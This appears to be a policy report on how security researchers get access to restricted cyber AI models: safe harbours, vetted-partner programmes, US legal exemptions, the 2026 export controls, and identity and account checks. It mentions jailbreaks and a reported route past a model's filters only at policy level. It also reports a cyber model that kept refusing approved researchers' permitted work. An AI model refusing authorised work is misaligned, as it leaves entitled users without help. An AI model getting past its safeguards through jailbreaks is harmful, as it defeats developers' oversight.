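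HackerOne's summary of the promises doesn't mention account suspensions, though the limited exemptions from terms of service might rule out a ban, depending on how the adopter applies them. The framework doesn't help defenders who want to use a restricted model, because it covers research on AI systems, not security work done with them.

### Project Glasswing and the invitation list

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model the public couldn't use. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the project began with 11 outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

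Anthropic also covered much of the cost, committing up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often part of a word). A safe harbour does not reduce the cost, which can matter as much as permission does to a volunteer who maintains free software.

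On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, adding sectors such as power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations whose software many others depend on, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Reuters reported that some were government organisations and that Anthropic declined to name the new partners (Dastin, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't check how consistently Anthropic applied its selection criteria.

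The best argument for a short list of partners is that it can protect people who aren't on it. When the maintainers of a widely used program find and fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits. A few hundred well-chosen partners could do more good than thousands of random ones, and a company can supervise a smaller group more closely. Choosing partners this way excludes most independent researchers, however skilled, because they don't maintain software that millions of people use.

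Anthropic itself did not think the list was enough. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, while Glasswing had about 200 partners. It also expected other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. It said it planned to send more invitations, including to safety testers, and to run a larger verification programme. In October, about six months after the launch, it merged Glasswing into that programme.

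OpenAI presented its own approach as a rejection of invitation lists. On 14 April its cyber researcher Fouad Matin remarked on "picking winners and losers", and OpenAI promised to make its tools as widely available as it could while preventing misuse. On 7 May, however, its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of a more capable model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for vetted defenders responsible for securing critical infrastructure.

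The model's abilities probably explain the caution. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, in which GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company in two of ten attempts and Mythos in three. OpenAI faced a similar risk and also started with organisations that protect essential services.

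The two companies still differed in how they treated everyone else. OpenAI let companies apply for access, and gave other approved users a version of GPT-5.5 for tasks such as understanding unfamiliar code and checking patches. Even users of GPT-5.5-Cyber could not use it to steal credentials or write malware. Matin's criticism was fair for the lower levels of access, but OpenAI was also deciding who mattered most when it gave access to its most permissive model.

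In August, OpenAI expanded its Daybreak programme to let companies such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike build the models into security products and services for their own customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A small business might benefit from a restricted model without applying to OpenAI, but it would depend on a supplier that OpenAI had approved.

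### Changes after complaints

Companies also loosen restrictions without publishing a new rule or inviting anyone. When a user complains about a refusal, the company decides whether to retrain the model, adjust the filter or change nothing. The user has no right to a change and may never learn whether the complaint had any effect.

Researchers approved to use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber reported that it kept refusing their requests. On 10 August, 95 days after that model's release, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber and said that the new model's higher completion rate addressed their feedback. OpenAI would probably have built a successor anyway, and outsiders cannot tell how much the complaints affected its plans. But OpenAI said that one aim of the training was to reduce refusals, and it measured a large change on its own test.

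Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, said that fewer unnecessary refusals helped authorised researchers "preserve momentum". He had early access to the model and OpenAI published his comment in its announcement, so he is not neutral. The complaints OpenAI says it answered also came from people already in its programme.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with some hidden safeguards that limited its help with developing advanced AI models. Open-source researchers objected, as did AI safety experts who usually side with the company. By the next day, Anthropic had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and decided to make the safeguards visible so that users would know when they applied, Fortune (2026) reported. The change concerned AI development rather than cybersecurity, and Anthropic warned that users might meet more false alarms while it refined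 the safeguards.

The first dated change to the cyber filters made them stricter. On 30 June, 18 days after the US government imposed export controls, Anthropic announced the classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique. In July, Anthropic published its list of blocked uses with an address for feedback and said the filters might change in response. Penetration testing and bug bounties remained blocked.

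Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards on 7 August, 59 days after the model's launch. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85%. This shows that Anthropic could reduce false alarms on a model already in use, although filters that mistake health questions for dangerous ones may be easier to correct than filters for dual-use security work.

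The general loosening of cybersecurity restrictions came with a new model, Fable 5.1. Public complaints about Fable 5 probably helped, but the company had planned from the start to refine its filters, and better classifiers alone could explain the improvement.

### What each group gained

For people who test models, the wording of policies has improved more than the protection they get. OpenAI widened its safe harbour before the 2024 letter appeared, which suggests that a specific request to a willing company can work quickly. HackerOne's standard text took another 22 months. The most useful change in practice may be Anthropic's open programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks, which came almost 28 months after the letter. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute it mainly to the government's action over Fable 5, because Anthropic then needed to show a credible way to handle such reports. If they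 are right, the letter contributed little to the programme.

Companies have made the least progress on the technical safe harbour, a promise not to close the accounts of good-faith testers. Neither Anthropic's disclosure policy nor HackerOne's summary explicitly includes one. A promise not to sue is of limited use to testers who can still lose access to the model.

Between April and August 2026, OpenAI released three models to approved users, with fewer restrictions than its public ones, and the number of organisations Anthropic had invited grew from about 50 to about 200 in two months. Nearly all of these gains went to defenders whom a company had already approved. The main exception was Fable 5.1, whose looser filters applied to every user.

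Commercial interest, rather than technical difficulty, probably explains why defenders did better than testers. Training a new model is expensive, while promising not to ban a good-faith tester mostly requires a lawyer and someone to review disputed cases. But a defender who meets too many refusals can switch to a competitor, as the engineer who moved to GLM 5.3 did. A tester brings a company bad news about its product, and the company loses little money if the tester leaves.

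## Exceptions in law and access that governments control

A company's promise not to sue a researcher binds only that company. If a tester gets a shop's chatbot to reveal another customer's order, that customer can still go to court or to the police, even if the chatbot's developer has promised not to sue. If the shop is abroad, another country's law may also apply.

In the United States, the two federal laws that worry researchers most are the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which forbids breaking into computers, and Section 1201 of the copyright law, which forbids breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works. Researchers have sought exceptions to both.

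### Computer-crime law

The CFAA makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and lets victims sue for damages. It contains no exception for research. In May 2022 the Justice Department partly filled the gap by telling federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research.

Under the department's definition, the researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, and must work in a way designed to avoid harm. They must also use the findings mainly to make that kind of product or service safer. Someone who hunts for flaws to extort the owner doesn't qualify. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer-crime section before bringing any charge under the act.

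Under the policy, prosecutors also should not charge someone only for breaking a website's terms of service. AI developers' terms often prohibit jailbreaks, so a tester who breaks those terms by jailbreaking a model from her own account should not be prosecuted for that alone. A tester who keeps opening accounts after a ban is probably in a weaker position, because the company has clearly withdrawn its permission.

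The policy most helps researchers who find flaws in products whose makers never invited tests. Bug bounty hunters need it less because they already have the owner's permission.

But the policy binds only federal prosecutors. A state can still bring charges under its own computer-crime law, a company can sue, and the Justice Department can withdraw the policy without asking Congress. The policy also covers only security flaws, while many AI testers look for other faults, such as discrimination or generating fake sexual images. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warned in late 2024 that existing legal protections may not cover such work. It added that the department was exploring protection for people who disclose flaws in AI.

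### The copyright exemption

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from the ban in section 1201, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. Petitioners must show that the ban itself is stopping them from doing something lawful, or soon will. Security researchers already have an exemption, but it covers only devices they have lawfully acquired and systems whose owner has agreed to the test. Researchers who test a chatbot on its developer's servers often meet neither condition.

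In the round that ended in October 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for a new exemption that would let researchers get around the safeguards on generative AI models to study bias. HackerOne, OpenPolicy and the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection of security research, supported the petition and asked for the exemption to cover other harmful outputs too. So did a group of academics that included Kevin Klyman, a co-author of the 2024 memo to Congress. The head of the Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote letters stressing the value of the research.

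Opponents of the copyright exemption included a trade association for app developers and the bodies that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They feared the wording would cover televisions and disc players, since manufacturers now build AI into them. They also argued that the real obstacle for researchers was the terms they had accepted when they opened their accounts, which the exemption could not change.

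The Register, Shira Perlmutter, largely agreed about the terms. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), she accepted that the research was valuable and probably lawful under copyright, but recommended refusing the petition. She found that researchers struggled because companies control the platforms and can close accounts, and would have the same trouble without section 1201.

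She considered each barrier the researchers had named. In her view, a person who logs in with valid credentials does not circumvent a login system, even if they opened the account after a ban. Most federal trial courts that had considered the question agreed that using valid credentials is not circumvention. A rate limit only slows a user down, and OpenAI's own documentation explains how to space out requests. The guardrails that stop harmful answers let through an almost endless variety of prompts, so they don't control access in the sense the law requires. A jailbreak prompt passes through the system like any other prompt and doesn't disable it.

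Perlmutter also found the evidence of harm insufficient. One research team had left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main jailbreak tests because repeated attempts led to account suspensions. She accepted that the suspensions hindered the team but found no sign that fear of section 1201 had contributed. The artist whom Midjourney banned had opened two more accounts and finished his project. She also cited the researchers' own safe-harbour paper, in which they acknowledged that legal protection would not prevent suspensions.

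The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a government agency that advises the Copyright Office on these petitions, disagreed in part. It thought section 1201 did apply when a researcher used a jailbreak to extract a model's system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives the model. It also gave weight to academics who said the law deterred them. Perlmutter replied that none of them had named a project they had dropped because of it. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, Suzy Wilson, the Copyright Office's general counsel, explained that the NTIA tends to consider policy, while her office asks what the statute authorizes it to do.

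Perlmutter also feared that an exemption could imply that any research outside it was illegal. She had serious reservations about authorising work on other companies' servers, where heavy testing costs the owner money.

The refusal still helped testers because the Copyright Office stated that, on the evidence before it, jailbreak prompts, new accounts after a ban and the usual ways around rate limits were unlikely to violate section 1201. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law concluded that a researcher threatened with a section 1201 lawsuit over these techniques may be able to call the threat bogus. Harley Geiger, who co-wrote that analysis, had reason to present the outcome as a win, since he had represented the Hacking Policy Council at the hearings and the council had asked for the clarification. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* was more reserved, concluding that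 the decision lessened the legal risk but fell short of the protection the exemption's supporters had requested.

A court could still read the law differently. The decision also doesn't affect the CFAA, and for that reason Klyman and colleagues had warned months earlier that a copyright exemption alone would not be enough.

The next round began in June 2026. Blaze and Bellovin (2026), in *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, asked the Copyright Office to keep the exemption for good-faith security research, and Specter (2026) filed the same request. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) lists this exemption. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which faces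 opposition. The security exemption should therefore last until October 2030.

The Office has grouped the petitions for new or expanded exemptions, together with the disputed medical one, into ten classes. Its overview of the round doesn't show whether any of them concerns AI research. Supporters must file their evidence by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027, with replies due a month later. Perlmutter invited AI researchers to take part if they could show that section 1201 was harming their work. Her decision made that harder to show, because researchers who have read it have less reason to fear the law.

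### The June 2026 export controls

In June 2026 the US government removed access that researchers already had. On 12 June, three days after the launch of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick directing it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood the concern to be a reported way of getting past Fable's filters.

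The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Public users lost access to Fable, and the small group of Project Glasswing partners who had Mythos 5 lost access to it, even though Anthropic had already vetted those partners and the reported problem was with the filters on the public model.

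The order also gave companies a reason to collect more personal information. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised AI developers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. Such controls could exclude foreign researchers who pass every check on identity and purpose.

Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, organised an open letter urging the administration to reverse the restrictions. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* reported that more than 40 people had signed by Sunday evening, including the chief executive of the security company Sophos and the computer scientist Paul Vixie. The number later grew to nearly 150. The signatories argued that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify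 it, since other American and Chinese models could do the same things.

Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research". Other experts feared that developers would remove abilities defenders rely on rather than risk punishment. Researchers who spoke up could also face personal attacks. Anthropic had brought in an experienced bug hunter, who had helped the Defense Department set up its bug bounty programme, to assess the reported flaw. The administration responded by calling the researcher a "radical Democrat".

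Early in the suspension, David Sacks, who was still at the White House, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and that the controls would end as soon as possible, InfoQ (2026) reported. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) put the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

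The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Besides training the stricter classifier, Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

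Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Bove's report mentions the open letter. Both describe two weeks of work between the company and the government. The letter may have added pressure in private, but its signatories did not get the outcome they had argued for. They said there was no real risk to fix, and the government lifted the controls after Anthropic had tightened the filters. Katie Moussouris, a signatory who runs Luta Security, had warned that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. The new classifier produced more false alarms, which supported her warning.

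When Fable 5 returned to the public worldwide, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for the wider group of Glasswing partners, both American and foreign.

### Early access for governments

Ten days before the directive, the White House published an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under it, developers can voluntarily give the US government a preview of certain powerful models before any other trusted partner sees them. The threshold that determines which models count is classified, and the think tank RUSI objected that outsiders therefore cannot check how officials apply it. RUSI also warned that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded." Events on 30 June gave this warning some support, because Anthropic promised early access in the same announcement that reported the end of the controls.

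This preview gives independent researchers no access. The order does set up a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, which Axios expected to handle reports of jailbreaks. The clearinghouse could give testers somewhere to send a finding when a company ignores them, but it would not protect them from a ban or a lawsuit.

The government also gained a say in who could use Anthropic's most capable model. It approved the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic did not name them or publish the criteria. The company said it would keep coordinating with officials as it expanded access, and gave no end date. If that arrangement continued after Glasswing merged into Anthropic's three-tier programme in October, applicants for the most capable models must satisfy both the government and the company.

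The European Union's AI Act gives regulators access to general-purpose models by law. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand documents and other information from a model's maker. Article 92 lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, evaluate a model itself. It can do so when the documents are not enough to determine whether the company is complying, or when it wants to investigate Europe-wide risks. The office can request access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, and can also request source code. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline, and a company that refuses can face a fine. These powers have applied since August 2026.

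Of these arrangements, only the Commission's power under Article 92 to appoint independent experts could give an outside researcher access to a restricted model, and researchers can't invoke it themselves. RUSI found two further obstacles. Companies are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it regulates them, and the EU's code of practice for developers calls for "appropriate access" for evaluators without defining the phrase. Neither article helps security teams that want to use a model to protect their own systems.

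### Lobbying governments as a strategy

Laws and official policies apply to every developer. The Copyright Office's reading of section 1201, for example, covers tests of models whose makers exclude jailbreaks from their own programmes. Klyman and colleagues reported in 2024 that several companies had said they would not change their policies until the government compelled them. Klyman's group urged Congress to add a safe harbour for AI research to the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill on researchers' access to social media. They also wanted the Pentagon's bug bounties for AI models to cover unsafe behaviour as well as security flaws.

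The main drawback of relying on legal exceptions is delay. AI researchers who lost their bid for a section 1201 exemption in October 2024 can't get a different answer from the Copyright Office until about October 2027, when the models they wanted to test will be long out of date. HackerOne's standard safe harbour came sooner, but companies are free to ignore it. The Justice Department's policy shows that an agency can act without new legislation, but a later administration could reverse the policy just as easily.

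Governments can restrict access much faster than they grant it. The June directive took effect on the evening it arrived and overrode checks that Anthropic's partners had already passed. The controls ended only after private negotiations in which independent researchers had no formal role. Stamos's letter was organised quickly, but as a protest against a decision already made.

Governments also have more leverage over a company that negotiates alone. Bove recounts that earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. RUSI argued that a company in that position has little room to refuse a "voluntary" request, and that a shared industry standard would make such pressure easier to resist.

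Anthropic said in its statement on the directive that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. Such a statute could help researchers if it required officials to give reasons for blocking a model and to exempt users who have already passed a company's checks. It could also require companies to keep the accounts of good-faith testers open, a requirement the Register of Copyrights has no authority to impose.

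## Checking who the researcher is

No law requires AI companies to give security researchers access to their restricted models, so researchers have to apply to the company that made the model. Anthropic and OpenAI both ask applicants to prove who they are, describe their security work and protect their accounts against theft. Google has a similar programme, but only for organisations.

### Applying as an individual

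The bug bounty hunter whose exploit request was blocked by a filter could apply to Anthropic for access from an ordinary paid Claude account. Applicants verify as either a business or an individual, and individuals can get only the lowest tier, Defense Access.

According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a researcher needs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and a phone with a camera in case she has to take a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept photocopies, student cards, employee badges or digital IDs. Persona, an identity-verification company, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can look at the records on Persona's platform, for instance to review an appeal, but says it keeps no copies of the images and uses the data only to confirm who people are.

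She then describes her security work, says how she will use Claude, and accepts the programme's terms. Applicants for Defense Access must also declare that they use multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides a password. They must replace their API keys, the secret codes that let a program use the model, at least every seven days. Anthropic aims to reply within two days. Van de Meer went through the process on the same September day that a filter interrupted his coding session, before Anthropic introduced its three tiers.

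OpenAI requires individual applicants to secure their accounts before they show any documents. Under the steps it listed in November 2026, an applicant must have an eligible paid plan and turn on a setting called Advanced Account Security. She registers at least two secure sign-in methods, one of them a physical security key, a small device that plugs into a computer or taps against a phone. She also saves a set of recovery keys, and OpenAI signs her out everywhere. She can start the identity check only after signing back in. After the check, she chooses which physical key to use for Daybreak. OpenAI may still reject an applicant who has finished every step. Applicants must be at least 18, and OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region.

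A passport and a matching selfie show that a particular person was present when the application was made. They don't show that this person does security work or will be the one using the account next month. The check still makes misuse harder, because a banned user can't return just by registering a new email address, and investigators have a name to start from. However, Infostealers, a website about password-stealing malware, describes an established darknet market in accounts that have already passed identity checks.

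### Applying as an organisation

The penetration tester can't get access for exploit development by applying alone, because both companies reserve it for organisations. If she works for a testing firm, an owner or administrator of the firm's Anthropic account has to apply, give the firm's legal name, address and registration number, and go through the same document check as an individual. The firm needs a second approval before it can use the model on clients' systems.

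OpenAI also uses Persona to check companies. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the firm fills in an intake form, and Persona then emails the firm's contact to complete a "Know Your Business" check, the kind banks use to establish that a corporate customer is real. OpenAI then assesses whether the firm is eligible and suitable, and tells it which tier it can have. After approval, access stays off by default until an administrator turns it on for particular users or projects.

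A business check confirms that a company exists and that someone has put their name to the application. Almost anyone can register a company, so the check is weak evidence that the firm's business is security testing.

### The tiers compared

The table gives OpenAI's published rules for Daybreak as of 30 November 2026 and Anthropic's for its Cyber Verification Program as of 2 December.

| | Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Defense Access (Anthropic) | Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Specialized Access (Anthropic) |
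|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Individuals, companies, governments | Businesses and enterprises | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Models with fewer blocks | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Those four, GPT-6 Astra, the GPT-6.1 and 6.2 models, and GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber by separate approval | Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet, from Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 onwards | Same models as Defense Access | Same models as Defense Access |
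| Work unlocked | Code review, vulnerability triage, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development, vulnerability research | Incident response, malware analysis, triaging and validating vulnerabilities | Penetration testing, red teaming, exploit and attack-tool development | Testing critical infrastructure; research into the most severe techniques |
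| Evidence | Individuals: identity check and hardware key. Organisations: business check and eligibility review | Separate eligibility review; enforced single sign-on | Identity or business check; description of the work | Also professional credentials or proof of an established security team | Also authority to test such systems, and a list of work the middle tier blocks |
| User limit | None published | None published | No default limit for organisations | 75 | 25 |
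| Target wait | None published | None published | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None set |

For an independent researcher, the most important difference is which models each programme covers. Defense Access covers Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic does not offer to the general public. Daybreak Blue does not relax the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, so an approved individual must switch to an older model, such as GPT-6 Sol, to get fewer refusals. For someone with Blue access in an organisation approved for Red, the relaxed safeguards also cover GPT-6 Astra and two of the GPT-6.1 models.

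OpenAI has also narrowed who can get access to Red, the higher tier. When it launched Blue and Red in August, it said they were available to approved individuals and organisations. By November, individuals could no longer apply for Red, though OpenAI said some might have it as an exception.

Anthropic caps the number of users at each approved firm, which limits how many people there could misuse the model or lose a password. Every administrator of the firm's account counts towards the cap, and a firm that exceeds it loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. At the two higher tiers, the firm can add only people on the team it named in its application.

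Applicants wait longer when people have to do more of the checking. Anthropic can aim for two days at the lowest tier because the check is mostly a document, a selfie and a short description. Red Team reviews are taking longer than their two-week target because of high demand, but applicants who qualify for Defense Access get it while they wait. Anthropic reviews every Specialized Access applicant with the US government and doesn't promise a date.

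### Evidence of professional work

At the lowest tier, Anthropic relies mostly on the applicant's own description. Help Net Security reports that individual researchers may qualify if they have a record of reporting vulnerabilities, and a public bug bounty profile is an easy way to show one.

Anthropic wants third-party credentials for Red Team Access. Most come from bodies that existed long before these programmes, and all the credentials were designed for other purposes.

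| Credential | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| CVE Numbering Authority listing | The organisation may assign official numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws | Whether it tests other people's systems, since many such authorities are software makers |
| Recent CVE credit | The firm found a flaw that entered the catalogue | How serious the flaw was, or how much other work the firm does |
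| Full membership of FIRST, the international forum of incident response teams | Other response teams have accepted it as a peer | Whether it does any offensive work |
| CREST, CHECK or FedRAMP 3PAO accreditation | An industry body or a government scheme has assessed the firm's testing | Whether a particular client has agreed to a particular test |
| Offensive security certificates such as OSCP, GPEN or CREST Registered Tester | A named person has passed an exam in breaking into systems | What that person does with the skill |

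A testing firm needs only one of the first four, in its own name. A smaller firm with none of them can still apply, but must show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past year. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check on a public registry, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

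A company's internal red team has to prove that it is part of a real security programme. Accepted evidence is the cybersecurity section of an annual report, a current ISO 27001 or SOC 2 Type II document (two common audits of how a company protects information), or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. The team must also name its leader, give its approximate size, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It shows that it can do the work by providing certificates, published research or a redacted report.

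These rules favour companies over equally skilled individuals. A freelance researcher with an OSCP and a long list of CVE credits can't apply for Red Team Access. A one-person company with a single recent credit in its own name appears to have the proof required of a testing firm, though it must also meet the security requirements. Anthropic warns that meeting the listed criteria doesn't guarantee approval, so a reviewer could still reject that company. Favouring companies makes some sense for accountability, because a company can supervise its staff and has a business to lose, but being a company is a poor measure of competence or honesty.

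OpenAI publishes much less about the evidence it accepts. It tells applicants it may ask about their organisation's cybersecurity capabilities and the work they plan to do, but does not list the certificates or accreditations that would satisfy it.

This evidence concerns what people have done or can do. An offensive security certificate shows that its holder can break into computers, but a talented criminal could pass the same exam. Still, the credentials exclude people who have never worked in security, and a registered firm risks its reputation if it makes a false claim.

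### Protecting approved accounts

Checking an applicant thoroughly achieves little if a criminal can then steal the account, so both companies have tightened their sign-in rules several times in 2026.

Passwords are vulnerable to phishing, in which a fake login page tricks a user into typing a password and even a one-time code. A passkey resists this because the user never types a secret. During setup, the user's device creates a pair of matching keys, gives the public one to the website and keeps the private one. At each sign-in, the website sends a random message, the device signs it with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. The device ties each passkey to one web address, so it won't use the passkey on a fake page at another address.

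Many passkeys are stored on a phone or in a password manager and sync between devices, so someone who takes over the syncing account may be able to use them. The private key in a physical security key never leaves the device. OpenAI requires individuals to register at least one physical security key, which sends a signed statement of its make and model during registration so that OpenAI can confirm it qualifies. A passkey stored on a phone, on a computer or in a password manager does not qualify.

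OpenAI announced in *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (30 April 2026) that individuals using its most permissive models would have to switch on the stronger sign-in setting from 1 June. In August the company extended a hardware-key requirement to every individual Daybreak account, and later gave existing users until 1 October to comply. Organisations could instead declare that their own single sign-on system resisted phishing.

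According to FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models*, a credential that nobody can phish, copy or sync makes a compromised account harder and more expensive to create, check and resell. The FIDO Alliance is the industry body behind passkeys and has an interest in the argument, but its reasoning about signing in is sound. However, a physical key does not prove who is holding it. An approved researcher could lend her key to a friend or sell it with the account, and OpenAI would see an ordinary login.

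Thieves can also skip the login by using malware to copy a session token, the data a browser stores to keep a user signed in. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, examined a 7-gigabyte collection of stolen data that appeared on Telegram in August 2026. It came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries and contained thousands of unexpired session tokens for technology and AI services, along with dozens of valid API keys. A thief who loads such a token into a browser is already signed in, whatever kind of key the owner used to log in. Kirk works for Okta, which sells products against this kind of theft, but the security company Hudson Rock has also found stolen session data for Claude in its own collection, according to Infostealers.

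Short-lived credentials limit the damage from theft. OpenAI's stronger sign-in setting shortens sessions, and under Anthropic's seven-day rule a stolen API key stops working within a week. That is still long enough for an automated attack like the one on Hugging Face, which lasted about five days. From 15 December, Anthropic will stop accepting static or long-lived API keys for Defense Access and will require phishing-resistant sign-in. It recommends a system in which a program proves where it is running and receives a temporary credential, which leaves no permanent secret to steal.

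At the higher tiers, the companies add checks on the computer and the network. By default, a program can use GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses OpenAI has approved, which would stop a thief who stole the key but lacks access to the firm's network. Anthropic requires Red Team applicants to use devices the organisation controls, restrict outbound network traffic and run background checks on staff. Specialized Access adds managed devices with malware protection, the most direct defence against stolen session tokens.

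The companies can verify some of these controls better than others. OpenAI can cryptographically check the make of a security key, and Anthropic's console keeps a workspace inactive until certain settings meet the tier's requirements. But Anthropic applicants only attest to controls such as background checks, so a careless firm could overstate them.

The stronger rules also burden honest users. OpenAI disables password sign-in and recovery by email or text message for these accounts. A researcher who loses all her sign-in methods can start recovery with a saved recovery key, but then has to wait 48 hours. If she has lost her recovery keys too, she may never get the account back.

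### Objective criteria and who chooses them

In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI argues that verification should replace hand-picked lists. It wrote that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves." According to OpenAI, a model's danger depends partly on who is using it and how much access they have, so access should be based on evidence about the user. The company wants to use clear, objective criteria, such as strong identity checks, and to automate them over time.

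The practical half of this argument is strong. Staff can't interview every small security team, as Anthropic's delays at the Red Team tier show. Published criteria also let legitimate defenders know in advance what to prepare. For routine defensive work, it may well be reasonable to require a passport and a security key in exchange for fewer false alarms.

But criteria that are easy to automate tend to measure identity, while the companies mainly want to know about intentions. A document can show that an applicant is called Maria and lives in Lisbon, but not what she will do with an exploit. In May OpenAI wrote that expanding access responsibly requires more confidence in who is using the model, which systems they are targeting, and whether the work is authorised. An identity check helps only with the first of these.

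A company's access criteria also determine who gets to defend themselves. OpenAI's requirement that Red applicants be organisations is objective, but it excludes all freelancers. Its regional rules exclude defenders in places Daybreak doesn't serve. Other criteria leave room for judgement. For example, OpenAI considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which an identity check can't assess. A firm already approved for Red needs further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber.

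OpenAI argued publicly for objective criteria, but Anthropic has come closer to publishing them for its upper tiers. An attacker can read published criteria and set about acquiring a company registration and a CVE credit. That may be why Anthropic keeps the right to refuse an applicant who meets every listed requirement. This discretion makes the rules harder to exploit, but reviewers may use it to favour applicants whose names they know.

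Google has kept more control over selection. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that Google had published no selection criteria when it limited its model Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber to governments and trusted partners in July 2026. Google launched a more formal scheme, the Fairwind Program, on 2 September. Flynn's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026) announced more than 650 partners and said that governments, operators of critical infrastructure and core technology platforms would come first. They receive a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, inside a Google tool that finds and repairs flaws in code.

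Organisations apply to Fairwind through their Google Cloud account team. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks each applicant's security history and ethical record. Partners must use phishing-resistant sign-in, restrict the model to their internal security teams and track which employees use it. Google announced no tiers, no route for individuals and no target waiting time. The bug hunter and most small testing firms would therefore do better to apply to Anthropic or OpenAI, although any Google Cloud customer can use the repair tool with Google's public models.

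### One check for several companies

A researcher who wants to use both Claude and GPT for restricted work has to apply to each company separately. Anthropic and OpenAI both send organisations to Persona for business checks, but passing one company's check does not count towards the other's. Anthropic controls the verification data that Persona collects for it, and says it shares that data with nobody else except where the law requires.

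An approval carries over between products of the same company. An organisation that OpenAI approves for its API is also approved for ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Anthropic lets an approved customer link accounts at Amazon, Google and Microsoft instead of applying again for each cloud service. But a customer who uses both companies' models through Amazon still needs approval from each developer.

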